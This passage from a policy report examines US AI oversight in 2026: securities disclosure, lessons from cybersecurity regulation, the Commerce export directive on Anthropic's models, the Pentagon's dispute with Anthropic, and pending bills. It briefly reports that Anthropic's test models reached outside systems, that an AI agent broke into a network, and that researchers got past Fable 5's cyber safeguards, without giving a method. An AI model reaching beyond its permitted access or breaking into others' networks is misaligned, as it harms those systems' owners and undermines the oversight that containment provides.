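Securities law, however, protects investors. A hospital can't sue under it just because an AI agent broke into its network, and investors have little to claim if the share price hardly moves. Companies can also often stay silent without violating it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a company's silence violates the SEC's main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

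A frank warning also protects the company that gives it. Basu, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic warned potential investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who buy shares after reading that can hardly complain that the company hid the danger, but the warning does not reduce the danger itself.

The SEC has shown little interest in asking companies to disclose more about AI. An advisory committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, but the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026) reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and two other commissioners were sceptical and thought the existing rules sufficient. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, had proposed guidance on which AI activities and risks those rules cover. Without such guidance,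 each company first decides for itself whether a bad safety audit matters to investors. OpenAI, which postponed its stock-market listing in September, doesn't yet have to file the regular public reports required of listed companies.

Kupor's argument also conflicts with the argument from candour. An audit has force under securities law because investors can use its findings against the company, but this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the findings vague.

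### How a voluntary order can bind in practice

Ropes & Gray wrote about Order 14409 that voluntary arrangements joined by many companies "have a tendency to harden into de facto standards of care". In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and its rivals' usual practice counts as evidence. Suppose five developers let the government test their models and a sixth refuses. If criminals use the sixth developer's model to rob a bank, the bank's lawyers will ask why that developer refused a test that the other five accepted.

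Companies also face more immediate pressures to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies outside the process might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners.

David Sacks fears that such a system will eventually become law. According to the investment platform Webull, he called the idea a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" on his podcast. He argued that regulators might then require open models to meet the same standards as closed ones and shut off any that could not. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, described how the SEC had gradually taken more control over FINRA's rules and decisions. It warned that an AI version could have similar power if federal law made its certification a condition of release.

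A voluntary order can bind companies in practice, but it does so unequally. A developer that sells to the Pentagon is under strong pressure to comply, while a start-up with no federal customers is under little, and officials know least about companies of that kind. Companies that do comply lack protections that a good statute would provide, such as a deadline for the government's answer and a right of appeal.

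## What voluntary and mandatory cybersecurity rules achieved before

American security officials and companies have had much the same dispute over the computers that run power grids, pipelines, banks and water systems. Private companies own most of this critical infrastructure. Since 2012 the government has tried voluntary advice, legal protection for companies that share information, and binding orders.

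### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

In February 2012, senators from both parties introduced the Cybersecurity Act. It would have made the owners of the most critical systems meet minimum security requirements, according to ZwillGen's *Cyber legislation sparring continues*. A rival Republican bill, the SECURE IT Act, relied on voluntary sharing of threat information and protected participating companies from lawsuits.

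General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, wanted binding requirements. He wrote to Senator John McCain, a sponsor of the rival bill, that "a purely voluntary and market driven system is not sufficient," as SecurityWeek's *General Alexander* reported. On July 31 he told Majority Leader Harry Reid that sharing information would not be enough without minimum security requirements. He said industry should help write the requirements, which should not be too burdensome, and companies would need incentives.

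Alexander, then the NSA director, wanted a civilian body to receive the companies' information and thought the Department of Homeland Security, rather than his own agency, should lead the work with infrastructure owners, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *NSA Director Says Security Standards Are Necessary for Critical Cyber Networks*. In 2026, Order 14409 let the NSA director decide which AI models to cover.

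The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, led the opposition to the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, arguing that the security improvements would cost too much (Security Magazine's *U.S. Senate Kills Cybersecurity Act of 2012; Business Balks*, 2012). The sponsors couldn't find the 60 votes they needed, so they made the standards voluntary and offered companies that adopted them partial protection from lawsuits. The Chamber still opposed the bill, and the sponsors said they were "baffled" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*). But the revised bill allowed existing regulators to make the voluntary practices mandatory. David Sacks has objected that voluntary review of AI models could likewise become mandatory.

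On August 2, 2012, the Senate voted 52 to 46 to advance the bill, eight votes short of the 60 it needed. Two weeks later, attackers erased the hard drives of 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Other attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic for weeks. Senator Joe Lieberman, a sponsor, cited both attacks in November, according to the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012). The bill again fell short of 60 votes, 51 to 47.

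Senator Chuck Grassley questioned Homeland Security's competence, saying it had spent nearly $500 million on a binding security programme for chemical plants and after five years had only begun to approve plans for the more than 4,000 sites. His example shows that a binding rule achieves little if the agency responsible for it can't administer it.

### The 2014 framework and the 2015 sharing law

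President Obama had promised to act by executive order if the bill failed. Lieberman warned that an order could set standards but could not protect companies from lawsuits. In February 2013 Obama told NIST to write a voluntary framework with industry, and NIST published it a year later.

The framework groups security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It lists results to aim for under each heading, such as controlling who can log in to a system. A company describes which results it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. It can use as much of the framework as it likes, and no inspector checks its work.

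Congress gave companies legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats in December 2015, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. For example, a bank that discovers attackers are using a certain website to break into its network can pass the address to the government or to other banks once it has removed personal information. The law shields the bank from liability and antitrust claims for doing so, and exempts the information from public disclosure rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Participants can also connect their machines to a government system that distributes such warnings automatically.

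The protections have since become unreliable. They lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, and they will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress acts (Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026)). In July the House passed a defense bill that would extend them through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the renewal to also stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. AI companies that rely on this law when they report software flaws to the government therefore depend on the outcome of an unrelated dispute.

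### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The attack hit the company's business network, but Colonial shut down the pipeline because it feared the attackers might reach the controls. Fuel stopped flowing for about five days, drivers queued at petrol stations, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

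The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Before the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, it relied on voluntary guidelines. It had offered to review Colonial's computer security, but the company postponed the review.

Less than three weeks after the attack, TSA issued its first binding directive to the owners of the most important pipelines. They had to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator who could be reached at any time, and compare their defenses with the guidelines. A second directive in July 2021 required specific protective measures. TSA could move this fast because a 2001 law passed after the September 11 attacks lets it issue urgent security directives without first asking for public comment.

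### How TSA rewrote the July directive

Pipeline companies complained that the July directive was too prescriptive and that TSA had consulted them too little. A fixed deadline for installing a patch may suit an office computer but not a machine that controls pumps and valves, because engineers may have to test the patch first and wait for a safe time to stop the equipment. TSA also had little experience of such machines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2018 that the agency's pipeline security branch had employed between one and 14 people over most of the previous decade.

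In July 2022 TSA replaced the detailed measures with four results that each company must achieve:

- keep the pipeline's controls running safely if attackers get into the business network
- stop unauthorised people from getting into critical systems
- monitor those systems continuously for attacks
- reduce the danger from unpatched software, starting with the most serious flaws

Each company writes its own plan for achieving these results. Once TSA approves the plan, the company must follow it, test whether it works and let inspectors check. A company that can't patch a control computer quickly may isolate it from other networks instead.

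TSA rewrote its binding directive in a year, while NIST took four years to publish the first update of its voluntary framework. This is good evidence that binding rules can adapt. The directive's expiry date forced TSA to reconsider it. TSA also made the new version public, after treating the first as sensitive.

The case supports the critics of regulation on another point, though. TSA issued the rule faster by skipping public comment, but it lost an early chance to hear from engineers about what would go wrong. Companies then had to work under the rule for a year before TSA replaced it.

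### The reporting law of 2022

TSA's directives covered only part of the country's infrastructure. In March 2022, after the attack on Colonial and an espionage campaign spread through SolarWinds software, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) described the law as a move from voluntary to mandatory reporting. Companies will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

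The law also addresses companies' fear that their reports will be used against them. Regulators can't punish a company based solely on its report, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass what it learns to prosecutors. Together, these rules give companies an incentive to report promptly that a purely voluntary system can't create.

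More than four and a half years later, the reporting duty still isn't in force. Congress left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there in November. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that, for now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

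The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many of them asked for changes, and the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists companies' objections to the rule's scope, paperwork and overlap with other reporting duties. A lapse in Homeland Security's funding in the spring of 2026 also delayed CISA's meetings with companies. The law is fair evidence for the argument that binding rules are slow. But TSA's first directive took less than three weeks, so most of the difference comes from the procedure Congress chose and the number of companies involved.

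### The verdict of the 2023 strategy

The Biden White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023, credited voluntary measures with real improvements but said the lack of mandatory requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". It argued that the market often put companies that invested in security at a disadvantage, and it called for rules based on results, like TSA's revised directive. The strategy gave the administration's judgment but didn't measure how many attacks either approach had prevented.

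The administration soon found that it lacked the legal power to do this everywhere. In the same month, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the instruction, and the agency withdrew it in October.

Water systems show that a legal duty may not be enough. A 2018 law requires larger systems to assess their risks, including those from cyberattacks, and prepare emergency plans. In May 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of that law. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment.

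### Evidence that either approach reduced harm

Neither side has good public evidence that its approach reduced the number of successful attacks. The government doesn't know how many companies use the voluntary framework. The GAO found in 2022 that federal agencies had determined the extent of its use in only three of the 16 infrastructure sectors.

The sharing law's record is also hard to judge. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of warnings shared through the automatic system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the legal protections were in force throughout. An advocate of renewal quoted by Inside Cybersecurity argued that the law had succeeded, since people in cyber policy had stopped discussing information sharing. That may mean companies were satisfied, but it doesn't show how many attacks the shared warnings stopped.

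The lapses offered a rough test of whether legal protection matters. According to MeriTalk, Senator Gary Peters said that during the first lapse, one company took 24 hours to share details of attacks, which it used to do within 30 minutes. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Both accounts could be true, since companies with established habits may keep sharing while cautious lawyers slow others down.

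The lack of clear protection may matter more for AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, the GAO reported in November 2026 that experts worry uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. Daniel thinks the 2015 law already covers much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks.

No public figures show that the pipeline directives reduced attacks either. No attack since 2021 has shut down an American fuel pipeline on the scale of Colonial, but none had before Colonial, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the directives worked. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that TSA needed to better track whether companies were following the directives.

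The best figures on binding rules come from the government's own networks. Since November 2021, CISA has ordered civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using, with a deadline for each. In 2023 it reported that agencies fixed these flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. Some of the difference is probably because these flaws were more urgent. Faster patching removes openings for attackers, but CISA's figures don't show how many break-ins it prevented.

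National statistics can't show whether cybersecurity rules have worked. The FBI received 649 ransomware complaints from critical infrastructure organisations in 2021, 870 in 2022 and 1,193 in 2023. Most of these organisations had no general duty to report, so the rise could reflect more attacks, more willingness to report them, or both. The 2022 incident-reporting law would give officials a better count, which they would need to tell whether any other rule works.

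### How far the comparison applies to AI

There are far more infrastructure operators than frontier AI developers. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal on AI reporting to cover at most 15 companies, while CISA's proposed rule would cover about 21,000 times as many organisations. Officials could inspect so few AI companies individually and discuss each one's plan with its engineers. Regulators should therefore be able to avoid much of the 2022 law's delay and paperwork with AI rules.

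However, frontier developers often know more about their models than any official does, whereas government specialists could have told Colonial to close an unused account or require more than a password. A detailed government checklist for AI would therefore probably be wrong or soon out of date. TSA's second approach suits frontier developers better, because the company chooses the method and has to prove that it works. Officials would still need enough skill to recognise a bad plan, and it is doubtful that they would have it, given the small budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

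The gap in expertise is narrower for basic precautions. Anthropic's test models reached outside systems partly because nobody had checked an internet connection, and an inspector could ask about that without understanding the models.

Foreign competition is the main limit on comparing infrastructure rules with AI rules. Delaying an American AI model can help a Chinese developer catch up, while delaying work on an American pipeline doesn't send its customers to a Chinese competitor. The infrastructure record therefore doesn't show how much a long review of each new model would set back American developers, so it is better evidence for duties that hardly slow a release, such as reporting incidents or protecting model weights.

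Colonial also had strong reasons to prevent the attack, which cost it revenue and a ransom and angered the public. Yet the company had left the old account open and postponed a free review. An AI developer whose agents break into someone else's network may lose much less, so its self-interest is a weaker safeguard than Colonial's was.

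## What the government does without a statute

No agency has the kind of power over AI developers that TSA has over pipelines, but in 2026 officials twice used older laws to bind one developer, Anthropic. In February and March the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military work because the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its models. In June the Commerce Department, which wanted more restrictions on Anthropic's technology, issued an order that led the company to withdraw its two newest models.

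### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to a few customers because it was worried about hacking, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Fable 5 had safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anyone who got past them might gain abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public.

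Within days, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to do that. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the Commerce Department acted about 24 hours after the discovery. Technology-policy analyst Martijn Rasser (2026) gives this account in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Amazon had mixed interests because it invests heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Claude but also develops rival models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that NSA reviewers also raised concerns, though the government has not published their findings.

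On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person". Fortune (2026) noted that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Online services rarely know their users' citizenship, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

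The government's reported reasons were national security and "diversion", the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Anthropic replied that Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company called the weakness minor and said other AI models had it too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

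Both sides could be right about the weakness. The same trick may work on many models but be far more dangerous on one whose safeguards restrict access to Mythos 5's abilities. To judge the danger, outsiders would need to know what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, and neither the government nor Anthropic has given a full public account.

On June 26 the administration partly eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico. Mythos 5, the more capable model, may have come back first because it had few users and Anthropic could check them. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Rasser also dates Fable 5's public return to June 30, but Anthropic wrote that day that it would begin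 restoring access "tomorrow", in a notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's main power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A person who wilfully violates the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, so Anthropic could not treat Lutnick's letter as advice.

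The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. It has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national anywhere instead of a few named buyers. The article also said that the power to send these letters applies to activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. If Lutnick relied on that power, he would have had to connect a weakness in cyber safeguards to such weapons.

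The government relied on the idea of a deemed export to reach foreign nationals inside the United States. When a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the United States, the export rules treat this as an export to that person's home country. For example, a California chip maker that shows a controlled design to an Iranian engineer on its staff is deemed to have exported it to Iran, because the engineer could take the knowledge home.

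Using a hosted AI model doesn't fit the idea of an export well. The user sends a request to a data centre, which runs the model and returns an answer, but the user never receives the weights or source code. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis pointing out that when a foreign national uses a model on American servers, the software stays in the country. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that a company doesn't export anything merely by providing computing capacity over the internet.

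The government's best reply is that a model's answer can itself contain controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for making something on the export list. But then the export would be that particular answer, which could justify requiring a licence for dangerous technical help but hardly for harmless requests from abroad, such as a French user asking for a recipe. Officials could also argue that someone who can direct a powerful model from abroad gains much of what export controls are supposed to deny. That is a sensible reason for Congress to extend the law, but it doesn't show that the 2018 law already covers this kind of use.

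Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority" the government could invoke. The 2018 law exempts export decisions from the usual court review of an agency's reasoning, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, which left the court little to block. The court has issued no known ruling, and on July 23 Rasser still called the legal question unsettled. The department could therefore send another developer a similar letter, and that company would have to decide whether to obey an order that may be unlawful or risk criminal penalties.

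### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. These facts appear in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, who sits on the federal district court in northern California.

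In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a supplier should not have a veto over the military.

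Some accounts date the supply-chain label to February 2026 and others to March. Hegseth announced it in February but completed the legal steps in March:

- January 9: Hegseth orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- February 24: He gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause.
- February 26: Amodei publicly refuses.
- February 27: Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announces the supply-chain label on social media.
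- March 3: Hegseth signs the formal determination.
- March 4: Anthropic receives two letters, each citing a different law.

Hegseth's post went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. He said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which have Pentagon contracts and also supply Anthropic with computing power. The formal letters were narrower, covering what the Pentagon and its contractors could use in military systems.

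Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the government's reasons in a memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. In a later court statement, he traced this claim to a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

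Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the label was issued, that the company did not object to that use.

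A military commander has good reason to avoid a system whose maker might withhold permission during a battle. But the Pentagon could have avoided that risk by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic sued over the additional measures, which labelled it a danger to the country and threatened its business with other customers.

### Two laws and two verdicts

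Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The courts reached opposite results.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
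| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same acts of sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court, northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

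Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and struck it down in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also held that Hegseth had no power under section 3252 to make contractors stop all business with the company.

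Her decision drew heavily on the technical evidence. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

The government's conduct also weakened its case. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security as an alternative to declaring it a risk. On March 4, the day the letters arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Agencies then sought to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

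Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. It said the military would need those versions because it could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

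The two courts can differ over the statutes without contradicting each other. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 definition. The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

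Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

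Neither case is over. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

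By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, the legal analyst Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. Hegseth's wider ban on business with Anthropic has no legal force, and Lin also set aside the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's instruction.

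### Contract terms, the Defense Production Act and informal pressure

The government could have put pressure on Anthropic without calling it a security risk. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so it could instead have bought from companies that accepted its "any lawful use" clause. A contract condition binds only companies that want the contract, but it can reach more companies when the Pentagon requires its contractors to impose it on their own suppliers.

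The effect on other customers mattered more to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon's business. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Few start-ups could survive such losses long enough to win in court. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case, partly because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict.

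The Defense Production Act gives the president more direct power. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to collect information about AI models. Another part of the law lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other work. Hegseth threatened on February 24 to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions.

He did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the law allows this. The government would argue that it was only ordering a product Anthropic already made. Anthropic could answer that it had never offered Claude on those terms, and that an order to retrain the model would demand a different product. Anthropic's case would be weaker if the Pentagon wanted only to use the existing model without a contractual limit.

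Officials can also apply pressure without a legal order. In late June the administration pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and the company complied. Without an order, a company has no written decision to challenge. An AI policy adviser who works with leading laboratories told Politico that companies were "walking on eggshells" because they feared that asking for clearer rules could bring export controls.

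### The argument from arbitrary power

Supporters of a statute argue that without one, officials will still restrict AI models, but suddenly and without stated standards. The June directive is good evidence for this. Lutnick issued it ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, before the agencies could have set up the order's voluntary testing, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observed. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and officials had no deadline for reviewing their decision.

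Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents some leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" and said it had stopped nearly all new releases. The stoppage was short, but a company planning a release in June had no way to know it would be. Anthropic's models returned at the start of July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9.

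Speed alone doesn't make an order arbitrary. If the Amazon researchers had found an easy way for anyone to use Mythos 5's hacking capabilities, officials were right to act within a day, and a good statute would need an emergency power for such cases. The statute could also require officials to state their evidence, confirm it with independent testers, and lift the order after a fixed period unless they could justify it again. Under those rules, officials might have suspended only the cybersecurity functions, if Anthropic could separate them from the rest.

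The Pentagon case fits the argument less well, because two statutes already applied and Hegseth still acted before completing the steps one of them required. Section 3252 required him to consult procurement officials, decide in writing that the exclusion was necessary, and conclude that no milder measure was reasonably available. He announced the label four days before he signed the determination, and Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The government conceded procedural errors.

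But the statute did give Anthropic something to enforce. Lin could compare Hegseth's conduct with a definition and a list of required steps, and she blocked the designation within a month of his announcement. Legion LegalTech had a much harder time challenging the export directive. The wording of a law also matters a great deal, since the same conduct was unlawful where Congress had written "adversary" and lawful where it had written "any person". A new AI law that let officials block any model posing "a risk to national security" would probably protect a company little more than the 2018 act protected Anthropic.

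Opponents of regulation, by contrast, argue that officials who stretched procurement and export laws this far could use a power to license AI models to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Lin's finding of retaliation is serious evidence for that fear, even though the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive behind the second designation. A licensing agency would also have more chances to apply pressure, because every developer would need its approval for every major model.

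The evidence that the June directive was also retaliation is weaker. Rasser thought an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but his argument did not depend on it, and the Brennan Center noted that the administration's allies had denied it. Officials also limited OpenAI's new model that month, although OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. General alarm about hacking explains both decisions at least as well as a grudge against Anthropic does.

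A larger gap in the opponents' argument is that officials used these powers without an AI statute, so refusing to pass one doesn't take the powers away. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might only be able to issue more private orders like the one to Anthropic. Someone who mainly fears abuse should therefore also want Congress to narrow the laws that officials used in 2026.

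Supporters have a similar gap to fill, because a new AI law would not automatically replace the existing powers. An official who disliked the result of a fair review could still send an export letter the next day. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict an American model on safety grounds, or require any export order to meet the same standards. The administration would probably resist losing a tool it can use within hours.

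Opponents also warn that large companies would capture a regulator and turn it against their rivals. Rasser, who wants Congress to create a review agency, replied that the June directive already had this problem, because one company's unverified claim led the government to shut down another company's product. An agency with its own testers could at least have checked the claim first. Whether it did would have depended on its independence and budget, and the Commerce Department's testing centre had little of either in 2026.

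The danger of abuse also depends on the kind of rule. An official who can forbid a release can demand something in return for permission, as Hegseth demanded new contract terms. A duty to report incidents within three days gives officials much less leverage, because the company can comply without anyone's approval. The Pentagon's conduct is therefore a stronger argument against a broad veto over releases than against binding rules in general.

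## Bills that would make oversight binding

The main bills before Congress in 2026 would require government tests, create a power to shut a model down after an accident, or require outside audits backed by temporary emergency orders. Most did not include a general veto over releases. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. A year later, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026.

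In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July, they introduced one part of it as a bill on frontier developers, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
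|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers earning at least $500 million a year from systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large companies |
| Trigger | Release outside the company | An incident that has already happened, outside testing | A new release, a safety incident or an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
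| Agency | Energy Department | Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce Department |
| What it can order | Access to the model, its weights and its training data | Limits on use, or a shutdown | A halt or limits on development, release or internal use |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order; prison for wilful defiance |
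| Secrets | Classified tests, but no clause on trade secrets | Exemption from federal and state public-records laws | Redacted public reports; public-records exemption for verifiers' reports |
| Appeal | None specified | To Homeland Security within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal district court |

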